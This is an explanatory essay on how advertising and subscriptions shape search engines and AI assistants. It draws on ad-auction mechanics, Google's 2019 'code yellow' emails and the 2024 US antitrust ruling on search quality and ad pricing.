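# Advertising and subscriptions in AI search: whether funding sets the product against its users

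## How search and AI answers earn money

AI search uses artificial intelligence to answer questions that people used to type into a search engine such as Google. A search engine returns a page of links, while an AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT writes the answer itself, often after searching the web. It does this with a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce its own. Both services are expensive to run, and most people use them for free. Advertisers often pay instead. This may give the company a reason to build something other than what its users would choose, and charging users may or may not remove that reason.

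### Who pays whom

An advertiser pays the search company, usually per click, to appear in front of the user. An organic result is a search result or answer that the service chooses without payment from whoever appears in it. A sponsored result appears because someone paid for it, and it normally carries a disclosure label such as "Sponsored". Ad load is the number of ads a user sees per search, answer or session. Economists who model these businesses treat it as a kind of price, because ads take up the user's attention. Google's advertising revenue passed $260 billion in 2024, as Xu, Chen and colleagues note in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026).

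Under a subscription the user pays the company directly. With a flat monthly fee, the company earns the same from someone who searches twice a day as from someone who searches fifty times, and every extra search costs it computing power. Its income depends on whether the subscriber renews. (This brings a temptation of its own, which is to skimp on the computing.)

Many companies combine advertising and subscriptions, typically by offering a free or cheap plan with ads and more expensive plans without them. OpenAI is the largest example among AI assistants. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes advertising as one pillar of the business, alongside consumer subscriptions, products for companies and fees from developers, and credits the ads with helping to keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion weekly users. Xu and colleagues cite slightly older figures of over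 50 million consumer subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in eighteen.

Advertising is so far a small part of OpenAI's income. Its ads were earning at a rate of $2 billion a year before the 2026 holiday season and $3 billion just after the Cyber Monday sales, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The company's total revenue was running at roughly $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to anonymous sources in a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). Ads were therefore about 4% to 6% of revenue. Annualized figures project a short recent period over twelve months, so a holiday spike inflates them.

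### How an ad auction picks a winner

Search companies sell most ad positions through ad auctions, which run automatically while the page loads. The trade publication Search Engine Journal describes the simplest form, which ranks each ad by the advertiser's maximum bid per click multiplied by the predicted chance that a user will click.

Suppose two hotels want the top position for a search for rooms in Lisbon. Hotel A bids $4 per click, and the system predicts that 2% of users who see its ad there will click. Hotel B bids $1, with a predicted click rate of 5%.

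| | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Score per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel A | $4.00 | 2% | 8 cents |
| Hotel B | $1.00 | 5% | 5 cents |

Hotel A wins and pays $2.50 per click rather than the $4 it bid. That is the lowest price that matches B's score, 5 cents divided by A's 2% click rate. (Strictly, A pays a cent more, since it has to beat B and not just tie.) Over 1,000 showings, A can expect 20 clicks, and the search company collects $50. B would have drawn 50 clicks in the same position.

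A wins the place even though users click B's ad more often, because the place goes to the advertiser that puts the highest value on being seen. A values a thousand showings at $80, and B values them at $50. Users' preferences still affect the result, because each bid is multiplied by the ad's click rate. If only 1% of users clicked A's ad, its score would drop to 4 cents and B would win. B could also win by bidding more than $1.60 against A's $4. The auction therefore rewards relevance, but a rich advertiser can still beat a more relevant one if the gap in bids is wide enough. A click is also only a rough sign of benefit to the user, since a misleading ad can attract many clicks.

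Google's real auction has more parts. Its help pages for advertisers list six factors, including the quality of the ad and the page it links to, the user's location and device, and the minimum scores an ad must reach to appear. In Google's example, five advertisers have scores of 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5, and the minimum for a place above the organic results is 40, so only the top two appear there. The advertiser with 80 pays just enough to beat 50, and the advertiser with 50, who has no eligible rival below, pays just enough to beat the minimum. Lowering the minimum to 25 would add a third ad above the organic results, while raising it to 45 would keep the same two ads but make the second advertiser pay more. Google therefore has a good deal of control over how many ads appear and what they cost, and its use of that control became an issue in the US antitrust case against it.

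### The warning from Google's founders

Sergey Brin and Larry Page described their prototype search engine in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), while they were doctoral students at Stanford University. An appendix discusses advertising, which was already the main business model of commercial search. When someone searched the prototype for "cellular phone", one of the top results was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. It ranked high because of PageRank, their method of estimating a page's importance from the links that point to it. They argued that a company selling phone ads would struggle to justify that result to its advertisers. They expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

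The example clearly shows that advertisers would dislike the result, but someone who searched for "cellular phone" in 1998 may well have wanted to buy one, and a shop's ad might have been more useful to them than a road-safety study.

Brin and Page's stronger example is a major search engine that did not return a large airline's homepage when users searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive ad on that search. A better search engine would have made the ad unnecessary and might have lost the revenue from it. Brin and Page had no proof that this was deliberate, but even if it wasn't, the company running the search engine had little reason to fix it quickly. They argued more generally that the better a search engine is, the fewer ads consumers need to find what they want, so improving search reduces the ad income that pays for it. They made one exception, for advertisers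 who want customers to switch products or who have something new to offer, because organic results don't make those ads unnecessary.

Brin and Page worried most about hidden bias. OpenText, a search company that reportedly sold places at the top of its results, caused an uproar and lost its standing as a search engine. They thought the market would tolerate subtler bias, such as ranking friendly companies slightly higher and competitors slightly lower. They proposed a transparent search engine in the academic world as a remedy.

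Google later adopted advertising. In 2007 the journalist John Battelle, who had written a book about search, reposted the appendix on his blog, citing the growing number of ads in Google's results as one of his reasons (Battelle, 2007, *For What It's Worth*).

### How ad revenue can pull a product away from its users

The most obvious way to earn more is to show more ads, or ads that users find harder to tell from organic results. Microsoft's engineers described a mild case on the blog of Bing, the company's search engine. The team had tested ads with extra links to parts of the advertiser's site. Revenue rose but user engagement fell, probably because the larger ads took up more of the page. The team then cut the average number of ads per search until the harm to users disappeared, and the feature still earned tens of millions of dollars a year. Microsoft was able to give the space back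 to users and keep most of the added revenue. If it had skipped that step, an ordinary revenue report would have shown a higher figure.

A search service loses ad clicks when a better organic result already satisfies the user, a problem called cannibalisation. A company can avoid this loss without sabotaging anything, by putting its engineers on other work or moving the good result further down the page. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports a series of large field experiments in which eBay's ads on searches for its own brand name had no measurable short-term benefit, probably because people who type "eBay" get to eBay anyway. The loss in that case falls mostly on the advertiser, who pays for visitors it would have had for free. But the search company's revenue from those clicks depends on users taking the paid link when a free one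 would do.

A service can also earn more when people need more searches to finish a task, because every new page is another chance to show ads. The clearest evidence comes from a bug in a Bing experiment that gave some users very poor results, reported in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012). Searches per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads had become more useful relative to the results around them. Bing's executives had two main long-term goals at the time, its share of all searches and its revenue per search, and the bug improved short-term measures of both.

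AI assistants can also earn money through steering, a newer method in which the content or wording of an answer moves the user toward a sponsored option. On a results page, the user can see the organic list next to the ads, but someone reading an AI answer can't see what the model would have written without a sponsor. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that readers can have trouble recognising ads when an LLM is instructed to blend them subtly into its text. US regulators treat advertising as deceptive if it misleads consumers into thinking it is independent, so an operator that steered users without labelling the sponsorship would run a legal risk.

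Xu and colleagues propose separating the writing of answers from the selling of ads. The LLM writes a complete answer with no ads in it. Separately, advertisers compete for the gaps between passages, using ads that they wrote beforehand and that the operator can check and label. An answer about a family trip to New York might have a gap after the paragraph on hotels and another after the one on transport. This prevents advertisers from changing the answer's wording. However, the operator still decides how the LLM writes, and still has an incentive to favor longer answers because an added section, such as one on hotels, creates another gap to sell.

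### When a worse product pays

With all of these routes, the company risks users noticing and leaving. A change that harms users is profitable when the extra ad revenue exceeds the future revenue lost from users who leave because of it. This can be written as *R* > *n* × *V*, where *R* is the extra ad revenue, *n* is the number of users who leave, and *V* is the future revenue each of them would have brought in.

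If users click an ad on 10% of 1,000 searches, at $2.50 a click, the company earns $250. Suppose its engineers then find a better organic result that answers the question for many of these users. If showing it reduces ad clicks to 6%, revenue falls to $150. The harmful choice is to leave the better result out, and *R* is the $100 the company keeps by doing so.

*V* determines how many users must stay because of the improvement to repay the $100. Each search on the improved page earns 15 cents, so a user who stays and makes another 200 searches is worth $30, and four such users cover the loss. If each user is worth only $5, it takes twenty.

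The figure of four users covers only one batch of searches, but the better result cuts ad clicks every time it appears. Suppose the 1,000 searches are one month's use by 100 people. If the company makes the improvement and everyone stays, it earns $150 a month. If it doesn't, it earns $250 a month with all 100 users, or $150 with only 60. So on ad revenue alone, the worse page is more profitable unless it would drive away more than 40 of every 100 users, which very few single flaws in a search engine could do.

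The example's assumptions are harsh. It holds the price of a click at $2.50, but advertisers might pay more for the remaining 60 clicks if they come from people who are really shopping. It also leaves out new users whom a better product would attract. But it shows why the size of cannibalisation matters so much. If the improvement had cut ad clicks only from 10% to 9.5%, the break-even loss of users would have been 5%. A company that charged the same hundred people a flat fee would lose nothing when they stopped clicking on ads. Keeping even one more of them would be worth that person's fee, less the cost of the improvement.

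### What pushes the other way

Companies know about this trade-off, and some have measured parts of it. Kohavi and colleagues compare Bing's accidental gain to that of a shop that raises its prices and takes in more money at first, then loses customers to competitors. They split the monthly number of searches into three factors.

Searches per month = users × sessions per user × searches per session

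The bug had raised searches per user, which the authors regard as a bad sign when people are struggling to finish a task. They recommend judging experiments mainly by sessions per user, where a session is one sitting at the search engine, because satisfied people come back more often. The number of users is the factor closest to *n* in the rule above, but an ordinary experiment cannot measure it because the experimenters decide how many people go into each group. A company that relies on short tests will therefore measure the revenue side of the rule much better than the retention side.

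In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe a way to measure how the ads people see affect how often they click on ads later. They showed groups of users different ads or different ad loads, typically for about three months, and then gave every group the same treatment. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what users had learned. Users clicked more after seeing good ads and learned to ignore ads after seeing poor ones. Google changed its auction in 2011 to account for this, and over two years it cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about 50%, which the researchers say had a positive effect on both users and the business. They considered the belief that "more ads equals more money" misguided over the long run.

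The researchers worked for the part of Google that sells search ads, but Google halved its ad load, which is fairly good evidence that it believed the result. They measured users' willingness to click on ads, so the result gives Google a reason to show fewer and better ads, but much less reason to improve an organic result that makes a good ad unnecessary.

Damage to reputation is harder to measure. OpenText suffered once people learned it was selling its rankings, and AI assistants may have more trust to lose. In a survey of 48 people that Xu and colleagues ran in April 2025, 64.6% called ads in LLM answers unacceptable and only 4.2% called them acceptable. The most common worry was hidden influence. The sample is very small, and people's opinions of ads are a poor predictor of whether they will leave. OpenAI has since built an advertising business on ChatGPT worth billions of dollars a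 year.

Behaviour on Facebook suggests that most people put up with ads. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,810 American users installed a browser extension. For one group, the extension cut the ad load by 82%, and over six weeks these people spent only 6% more time on the site. The effect stayed small over nineteen weeks. If searchers behave similarly, a search engine that shows more ads will lose little use. But searchers may be less patient, because they don't have friends keeping them on a particular search engine. The extension also left Facebook's other content unchanged, so the experiment didn't test how people react when the results themselves get worse.

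For another group, the extension replaced each person's ads with ads Facebook had picked for somebody else. The number of ads stayed the same, but clicks on them dropped sharply, and in the long run these users spent 13% less time on Facebook. Well-chosen ads seem to help keep people there, or at least badly chosen ones put them off. However, neither removing the ads nor mismatching them changed how much money people said they would want in return for giving up Facebook for four weeks.

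## Google's 2019 search revenue alarm and the emails about it

In early 2019 Google's revenue from search ads fell behind forecast, and its executives argued by email over whether the people who build the search engine should help close the gap. The US Justice Department released these emails as evidence in its antitrust case against Google, though people often call them leaked. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC [2020]* (2023) lists them among the trial exhibits that the department posted online between September and November 2023.

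### The code yellow

On 5 February 2019 Jerry Dischler, a vice-president in charge of ads, and his colleague Shiv Venkataraman emailed a small group of senior managers to say they were "calling a code yellow for Search revenue". Google uses the term for a problem that needs urgent attention. Darin Fisher, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, forwarded the email the same day to Ben Gomes, then head of Search, and it survives in Fisher's message, *search revenue code yellow*.

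Dischler and Venkataraman gave three causes. The number of searches was growing much more slowly than forecast, particularly on desktop, and Chrome might be part of the reason. The ads team was launching its revenue-raising changes slightly later than the year before. Some advertisers and industries, including financial services and cars, were weak.

They asked the Search and Chrome teams to put one person in charge of an urgent analysis of the missing searches. The ads side took on the rest, which was to release the quarter's launches during February and speed up sales programmes. The alarm would end once the numbers matched the forecast for at least a week and the launches were on track to meet their revenue targets in full.

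In the code yellow, Dischler and Venkataraman asked Search only for a diagnosis. They also asked everyone to keep the message within the group, since Google prided itself on not asking its teams to worry about revenue. But the group included the people who ran Search, who were already under pressure to promise more.

### Gomes's objection

The argument had started four days earlier, in an email thread released as *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, 2023). Google's finance staff wanted Search to raise its target for daily users by three or four million, mostly on desktop in the United States and Germany. The increase was tiny next to the overall target of 1.85 billion, but Shashi Thakur, a senior engineering manager in Search, replied that Search had no way to produce an exact number of users. A finance executive then mentioned that the ads team was considering a code yellow. Thakur forwarded the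 exchange to Gomes with the comment "There was a good reason our founders separated search from ads."

Nick Fox, the head of product for Search, had more sympathy for the ads team. He compared Google to a factory, where revenue is price times quantity. The ads team worked hard on the price of each widget and felt that Search was neglecting the quantity. Fox agreed that Search didn't focus on quantity, but he thought its approach was right. He wrote that the ads team's methods had produced strong revenue growth and also "2.5 screens of ads on mobile queries".

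Meanwhile Google was about to adopt a company-wide goal of raising commercial searches, the kind people make when they may want to buy something, by 2% in 2019. Thakur suggested promising growth by 2021 instead. Google then dropped the number from its goals because a colleague feared that a leak would raise investors' expectations. Dischler was unhappy, and Fox asked why they couldn't keep the 2% and not count any improvements that reduced searches. Thakur answered that both kinds of change affected the same product and the same user, so they would work against each other.

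On 6 February Gomes wrote that he tended to agree "that we are getting too close to the money". He thought it was good for Search to aspire to more searches and users, and fine for his team to help investigate a loss of searches, "but not to help with revenue loss". He wanted more attention on privacy and on keeping users for the long run. He worried that growth was "all we are thinking about", but added that he "could be persuaded either way".

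When he testified in October 2023, Gomes played down the email as a moment of frustration about one particular goal and said that the ads team also wanted to keep users for the long run, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023). The thread gives his account some support, since much of it is about how to word a goal. But he was testifying for Google, and in 2019 he had gone beyond complaining about wording and suggested that Search consider refusing some of the work.

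### The unsent reply

The ads team met both conditions for ending the code yellow and closed it in late March, after seven weeks. Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of ads and Gomes's equal in rank, wrote to Gomes that "heroic RPM engineering" had solved the revenue problem, but that the "core query softness" continued. RPM is revenue per thousand searches, so Google had closed the gap by earning more from each search, which it can do with more ads, higher prices or better-matched ads. Raghavan expected Google to fall far short of its plan for the year without "drastic steps on the query side".

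Gomes drafted an answer on 23 March and sent it to Fox and Thakur first. He wrote that he was annoyed "both personally and on behalf of the team". A Bloomberg report in The Star, *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads*, quotes his examples of "user negative ways" to raise the number of searches quickly: turning off spell correction, turning off ranking improvements, or placing refinements (prompts to narrow the search) all over the page.

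If Google corrects the spelling when someone types "resturants in Lisbon", they get good results at once. Without the correction, they may have to search again, in which case Google records two searches instead of one.

"The easy ways are almost all bad," Gomes wrote. He also thought that using the number of searches as a measure would have "a subtly bad effect" on decisions about what to launch, even if Google ruled out the bad ways. This is a more realistic worry than sabotage. A team that must report its number of searches every quarter may give lower priority to a feature that answers people faster.

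The head of Search told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that he didn't believe he had sent the draft reply, and that he had been listing things Google would never do. The draft shows that he thought the goal rewarded things like turning off spell correction, but given his testimony, it isn't evidence that anyone proposed doing so.

### Why more searches can be good or bad

Thakur had explained the problem by comparing Google to a shopping mall. Each store is a task someone brings to Google, each product they look at is a search, and each purchase is a click on an ad. The Search team wanted people to come back often but also wanted each visit to be quick, which could mean they looked at fewer products and bought less that day. Thakur expected this to pay off in the long term, because people who found the mall useful would visit more of its stores.

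The calculation uses the Bing engineers' formula, with tasks in place of sessions. The figures below are invented and cover one person over a month.

| | Tasks | Searches per task | Total searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Google gets better, first months | 11 | 1.2 | 13.2 |
| Google gets better, later | 13 | 1.2 | 15.6 |
| Google gets worse | 10 | 1.8 | 18 |

In the first months, the better product loses 12% of its searches, while the worse one gains 20%. Bing's bug also increased searches. The better product's searches rise above their starting level only once the person uses it for enough new tasks. That may take longer than a quarter, and may never happen if they already use Google for nearly everything. Someone judging by this quarter's total searches would pick the worse product.

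Google responded by counting "semantic user needs", groups of searches with similar meanings made in one visit. If someone searches for "costume" and then "Halloween costume" in the same visit, that counts as two searches but only one need. The count should go up when people use Google for more kinds of task, but not when they have to repeat themselves. Gomes told the court that he and Raghavan's side had agreed on this measure because both wanted growth that was always good for users.

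Counting needs is a much better measure, but it is incomplete. As the lawyers and Gomes described it in court, if someone searches for "Halloween costume" and then leaves, that counts as one need whether they found a costume or gave up.

The government's lawyer also asked Gomes whether 78% of Google's revenue came from needs that took only one or two searches, and Gomes didn't know. If the figure is right, Google makes fairly little from long, frustrating searches. But it could still gain when a user needs two searches instead of one, since the 78% includes both cases.

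### Chrome and the mobile layout

The shortage continued after the code yellow ended. The next exchange, released as *Important SQV Update* (Dischler, 2023), runs from 30 April to 3 May 2019 (SQV evidently means search query volume). About seven months earlier, Chrome had changed its address bar in a way its managers considered better for users, but the change reduced the number of searches. The teams now discussed undoing it.

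Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, had been willing to roll back the change but now wanted to hold off. He wrote that everyone agreed the rollback was "worse for users and product usability", and that some people in a test of it had noticed the difference and called it a bug. His team had found other ways to increase searches. Two added new kinds of suggestions as people type, including completions nobody had searched for before, and could plausibly help users as well as revenue. He also planned experiments that would show more searches among the address bar's suggestions and move them closer to the top. The benefit of these to users is less obvious.

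Fox agreed that the change made users better off, but he doubted that it mattered much to their overall experience of Chrome, and the sums involved were large. He thought the greater harm from a rollback would be to the morale of Sabharwal's team. Dischler described the ads team as "neutral to mechanism" so long as it reversed the loss. He also hoped that, in the longer term, Chrome could increase searches while improving the product.

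Sabharwal wrote that, knowing what the Chrome team knew by then, "we likely would have not made the decision to launch" the address-bar changes until Chrome had other launches to balance them. The team would probably have held back changes it thought were good for users because those changes led to fewer searches. This is the most direct evidence of a conflict in these emails, and it concerns a browser feature that people used every day.

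On 3 May Dischler pressed harder, warning that if Google missed its plan, its sales staff would miss their quota for a second quarter in a row and the share price would suffer. He asked whether a rollback was worth reconsidering, or whether there were "very scrappy tactical tweaks" that would increase searches. He suggested, among other things, leaving more space around the search box on Chrome's new-tab page. He didn't want anyone to conclude that they were doing it "because the Ads team needs revenue", although that was plainly why he was asking. Sabharwal had already proposed deciding on the rollback at a meeting in two weeks, and the thread ends before any decision.

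Dischler also asked about "other ranking tweaks", probably meaning changes to the order of suggestions in Chrome's address bar rather than to Google's search results. He was replying to Sabharwal, who had used "search ranking" in that sense in the same thread.

Dischler also wrote in the email that the Search team was working with the ads team to launch a new mobile layout sooner, by the end of May, and that it would be "very revenue positive". In February Gomes had said that his team shouldn't help with revenue loss, but three months later it was apparently doing so, at least by bringing a launch forward. Dischler didn't describe the layout, so it is hard to tell whether users lost anything by it.

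### What Google means by separation

Google has long described its search and ads teams as separate. In 2015 John Mueller, who speaks for Google to website owners, described "a very, very strong firewall" between them and denied that Google made results worse to get people to click on ads. Search Engine Land quotes him in *Google Ads, Search and Chrome bosses discussed to boost ad revenue*, an article about the Chrome emails. Google's response to that article addressed only the pricing and quality of ads.

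In court, Gomes described a narrower separation. When the government's lawyer asked whether Google generally tried to keep the search and ad sides of the business separate, he answered "No". He said Google holds to the principle that advertisers can't influence their ranking in organic results, however much they spend, but that beyond this the teams "are both working on the same page". Dischler testified that the organic team doesn't use data from the ads team in its ranking. A Google spokesperson said during the trial that organic results are "not affected by our ads systems or by the ads we show".

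These statements are all compatible with the emails, since nobody in the exchanges described here asks Search to move a website up or down because of money. But a firewall against advertisers doesn't stop Google's own ads executives from asking the head of Search for more searches, which they did repeatedly. According to Pixel Envy's *Google Revenue Emergency Blurred Line Between Search, Ads*, one slide in a Google presentation from April 2019 describes a "strong separation between Ads and Search" and also has the two teams "working together to recapture this commercial intent". Pixel Envy notes that this isn't necessarily sinister, because people who want to buy something may welcome more accurate ads.

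Search Engine Journal partly defended Google, saying that the Chrome emails were between top executives and that Gomes was the only one from the search team. But Fox, who took part, was also from Search, and executives like these set a team's goals. Ordinary engineers may well have been shielded from revenue figures and still have worked toward a goal influenced by revenue.

Google had called Gomes as a witness to describe how it had improved search, particularly on phones, and he spent much of the day on voice search, faster answers and keyboards for Indian languages. The government brought out his emails in cross-examination, where lawyers have reason to quote the most damaging lines. His testimony about the improvements is also evidence, since it shows that Google kept investing in search while it made its money from ads.

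### Zitron's case against Raghavan

The emails reached a much wider audience in April 2024 through *The Man Who Killed Google Search* (Zitron, 2024), an essay by the technology writer Edward Zitron. It portrays Gomes as a hero and blames Raghavan for the decline of Google's results. Zitron writes that Raghavan was the "true mastermind" of the code yellow, that Google responded to it by undoing protections against spam, and that Raghavan then took Gomes's job.

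Parts of Zitron's account are accurate. Raghavan demanded drastic steps on searches, Gomes objected, and in 2020 Raghavan replaced him as head of Search. But Dischler and Venkataraman signed the code yellow, and Raghavan was one of the recipients. As head of ads, he may well have approved it or even asked for it, but the emails don't establish that or show why Gomes left, more than a year after his complaint. Zitron also emphasizes Raghavan's years at Yahoo, whose share of searches fell from 30.4% to 13.4% between 2005 and 2012, but that has no bearing on what Raghavan did at Google.

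Zitron's most serious charge is that Google rolled back quality improvements to raise revenue when it updated its ranking in March 2019, about a week before the code yellow ended. After the update, some sites that earlier updates had pushed down rose again. Zitron wrote that he was "guessing", but that the timing "heavily suggests" a rollback for revenue. Google called this "baseless speculation" in a statement to Search Engine Roundtable (2024). It said it had designed the update to improve results and hadn't rolled back its quality or anti-spam protections.

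Zitron's rejoinder, *In Response To Google* (Zitron, 2024), cites an analysis by Sistrix, which tracks search rankings. Sistrix found that 75% of the sites that gained from the March update had lost ground in updates during 2018. This is evidence that the update reversed some earlier changes. But the same pattern would appear if Google had punished some decent sites too harshly in 2018 and was now correcting the mistake. A trade journalist whom Zitron quotes in support of his case thought an actual rollback "highly unlikely".

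Raghavan's March email also counts against Zitron's theory. Raghavan, the ads chief, credited the recovery in revenue to higher earnings per search and complained that the number of searches was still weak. If Google had degraded its results to make people search more, he either hadn't noticed or didn't think it had worked. The update was only about a week old, so it was early to judge, but the only explanation anyone in these emails gives for the recovery concerns ads.

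In his reply, Zitron also cites Dischler's question about "a rollback". He concedes that those emails concern both Chrome and search, but he takes them as proof that Dischler was willing to suggest rollbacks in search and to push the search team around. The emails do show him pushing the team, but the rollback was of Chrome's address bar, and it came up more than a month after the March update.

He may be closer to the truth about how ads looked. In May 2019 Google redesigned its mobile results page, replacing the green label on ads with a small black one and making ad links look almost the same as organic ones. The date fits the "very revenue positive" layout that Dischler wanted to speed up, so the redesign may have been that layout. If so, the Search team helped rush out a design that made ads harder to spot. Even if the organic results were as good as before, users would have been worse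 off when they clicked on an ad by mistake.

In his unsent draft, Gomes wrote that most of Search's new staff, apart from those working on Google's voice assistant, had gone to "projects that are growth oriented", so many that he worried Google was neglecting research. He told the court that this was an overstatement, and that such projects aimed to serve more of people's needs, which isn't "necessarily at odds" with growth. Even so, pressure for revenue could have changed Google's results without anyone altering a ranking to make money, because it influenced which improvements engineers had time to work on. This explanation is less dramatic but better supported than the one in Zitron's *Requiem for Raghavan*, written after Raghavan left the Search job, which describes his rise as a "coup".

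## What the US court found about Google's search quality and ad prices

Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024, in the antitrust case that had brought the 2019 emails to light. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) holds that Google illegally maintained monopolies in general search engines, where it handled 89% of US searches, and in the text ads on those engines' results pages.

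The case was mainly about the contracts that made Google the default search engine on devices and browsers. In 2021 Google paid Apple, Samsung and other companies $26.3 billion under these contracts, almost four times its other search costs combined. But Mehta also had to decide whether Google could make its search worse, or its ads more expensive, without losing much business, and Google had run experiments on both questions.

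### An experiment with worse results

In 2020 Google made its search results worse for about three months to see what would happen. It weakened large parts of its ranking system, including Navboost, which learns from the results earlier users clicked, and the part that handles synonyms.

Google measures quality in IS ("information satisfaction") points, which it gets by having people rate and compare results. The experiment tested a one-point drop. Pandu Nayak, a vice-president in Search, testified that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the score by about half a point, so the tested drop was roughly twice as large. Global search revenue fell by between 0.66% and 0.99%.

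Mehta inferred that Google could significantly reduce its quality without losing significant revenue. He treated this as direct evidence of monopoly power, because a company with serious competitors would expect to lose users if it made its product worse. Later in the opinion he writes that Google "would not lose search revenue" at all, which overstates the result. Google's advertising revenue was $146 billion in 2021, so the loss would be about $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year, which is a large sum but a small share of the total.

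Google's experiment lowered revenue, whereas Bing's bug had raised it. The study therefore shows that Google would lose very little revenue by letting quality slip, not that it could earn more by giving people worse results. Letting quality slip might still be profitable if keeping it up cost more than the lost revenue.

Revenue is also a poor measure of how the drop in quality affected users. Some people may have searched less while others clicked on more ads because the organic results were bad, and these effects would partly cancel out in the revenue figure. The court's short account of the experiment doesn't separate them. Three months may be too short for people to change a habit, and Nayak warned that Google might lose far more traffic from a much larger drop in quality than this experiment suggests.

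Google also admitted that when it changes its search engine, it doesn't consider whether users will go to particular competitors. Mehta found this unsurprising, given the experiment. But Google regularly had raters compare its results with Bing's. In 2017, it found that Bing's first result arrived sooner 98% of the time, by about 300 milliseconds, and started a project that reduced the delay.

### How Google raised the price of ads

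Google's ad auction works much like the hotel example. The opinion gives the formula that Google uses to score each ad.

Score = bid × predicted click rate − β

The last term, β, stands for "blindness". It estimates how the ad will affect people's willingness to engage with ads in future, the effect Google's researchers had measured in their long-term studies.

The runner-up's score sets the price, so Google can charge the winner more by raising that score. Google's staff called the settings that do this "pricing knobs", and the court describes three of them.

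The first is squashing, which artificially raises the runner-up's predicted click rate. In an invented example, two shoe shops each bid $3 per click on a search for running shoes, and Google predicts that 10% of users will click on Shop A's ad and 5% on Shop B's. The table shows what happens as Google raises Shop B's predicted click rate in the auction. It leaves out β and the extra cent that the winner pays.

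| | B's rate in the auction | Winner | Price per click | Google's revenue from 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No squashing | 5% | Shop A | $1.50 | $150 |
| Some squashing | 7% | Shop A | $2.10 | $210 |
| Too much squashing | 11% | Shop B | $2.73 | $136 |

Without squashing, B scores 15 cents (5% of $3), and A, with a 10% rate, has to pay $1.50 a click to match that. When Google treats B's rate as 7%, B scores 21 cents and A has to pay $2.10. A pays 40% more for the same ad, position and number of clicks.

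In the last row, Google has squashed too much. B now wins with a score of 33 cents against A's 30, and pays a high price per click. But only 5% of users actually click on B's ad, so Google earns less than it did at the start. Google made the same distinction in an internal document, calling squashing "desirable" when it raised the price of clicks and "undesirable" when the ads changed places and so the price did not rise. The outcome was desirable about 60% of the time, and Google proposed to refine the method.

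Jerry Dischler, the ads executive who had co-signed the code yellow, testified that squashing was mainly meant to give smaller advertisers a chance against those that won auctions by a wide margin. Mehta didn't accept this. After the launch, about 95% of searches still showed the same ads, and Google judged success by revenue. He generally gave more weight to Google's internal documents than to testimony from executives who later distanced themselves from those documents.

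The second knob was format pricing, a charge for the extra text and links that make some ads bigger, which were free at first. According to one document, Google had "no way to say what formats should cost", but the charge was the best knob for large price increases. Format pricing made up about 20% of text ad revenue per thousand searches by the time Google replaced it.

In 2019, Google replaced it with an auction that occasionally swaps the scores of the top two ads at random. Advertisers can't opt out, but the leader can protect its place by bidding far more than the runner-up. The court read a Google document as showing that, in February 2020, this required bidding 370% more.

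Google tested how much of each increase it would keep once advertisers had reacted, for instance by lowering their bids.

| Test | What Google changed | Share of the first revenue gain that lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma Yellow, 2017 | Much higher format prices for 15% of advertisers, for six weeks | 50% |
| Kabocha, 2017 | Squashing | About 50% |
| AION, 2018 | A 15% change in format pricing, over six months | About 50% |
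| Random swaps, before the 2019 launch | Price of top ads up 5.91% on computers and tablets and 4.85% on phones | 40–50% |

The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google often raised ad prices by 5% to 15% at a time, gradually so that advertisers would mistake the increases for normal fluctuation. In one presentation, Google called a 10% rise "safe" because prices already moved that much from week to week. In a Google study, 85% of the explanations that advertisers gave for price changes were about themselves, their competitors or the season. Commenting on a strategy document, Prabhakar Raghavan asked why the discussion treated pricing as a game between Google and the advertiser when competitors were also players. The court, however, found no evidence that any rival held Google's prices down.

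Google also used the knobs to hit its revenue targets. According to the opinion, the top priority in a code yellow was to launch price increases, and at least one format-pricing launch came out of a code yellow. The "RPM engineering" that Raghavan praised in March 2019 may therefore have involved charging advertisers more for much the same ads, which would have had little effect on people searching.

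### Harm to advertisers and harm to users

Most of the court's pricing evidence concerns harm to advertisers. When squashing raises an ad's price without changing the page, the advertiser pays Google more, and searchers may pay indirectly if advertisers pass the cost on. The random swaps do change what searchers see, because they sometimes put the second-best ad first.

Google also gave advertisers less control. In 2020 it cut back the reports showing which searches had led to clicks on their ads. JPMorgan Chase estimated that the share of its keywords missing from these reports rose from 5% to 20%. Google had also widened the range of searches that could trigger an ad, so a shop that chose "kids clothing" could end up bidding on "kids winter wear for girls". This brings more bidders into each auction and pushes up prices. When Google first included misspellings, advertisers representing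 about 25% of ad revenue opted out, and in 2014 Google removed the option.

Wider matching can help users, for example when they misspell a word, but it can also show them ads from shops that don't sell what they want. The court counted it as a loss of quality for advertisers and didn't try to determine whether it helped or hurt users overall.

Google's defence was that its ads had improved by more than their prices had risen. Its expert pointed out that users clicked on about 10% of ads in 2011 and more than 30% in 2021. If better ads caused this, then users gained as well. Mehta thought the evidence weak, because the growth of online shopping and of mobile search would also have increased clicks. (So would ads that are harder to tell from organic results, though he doesn't mention that.)

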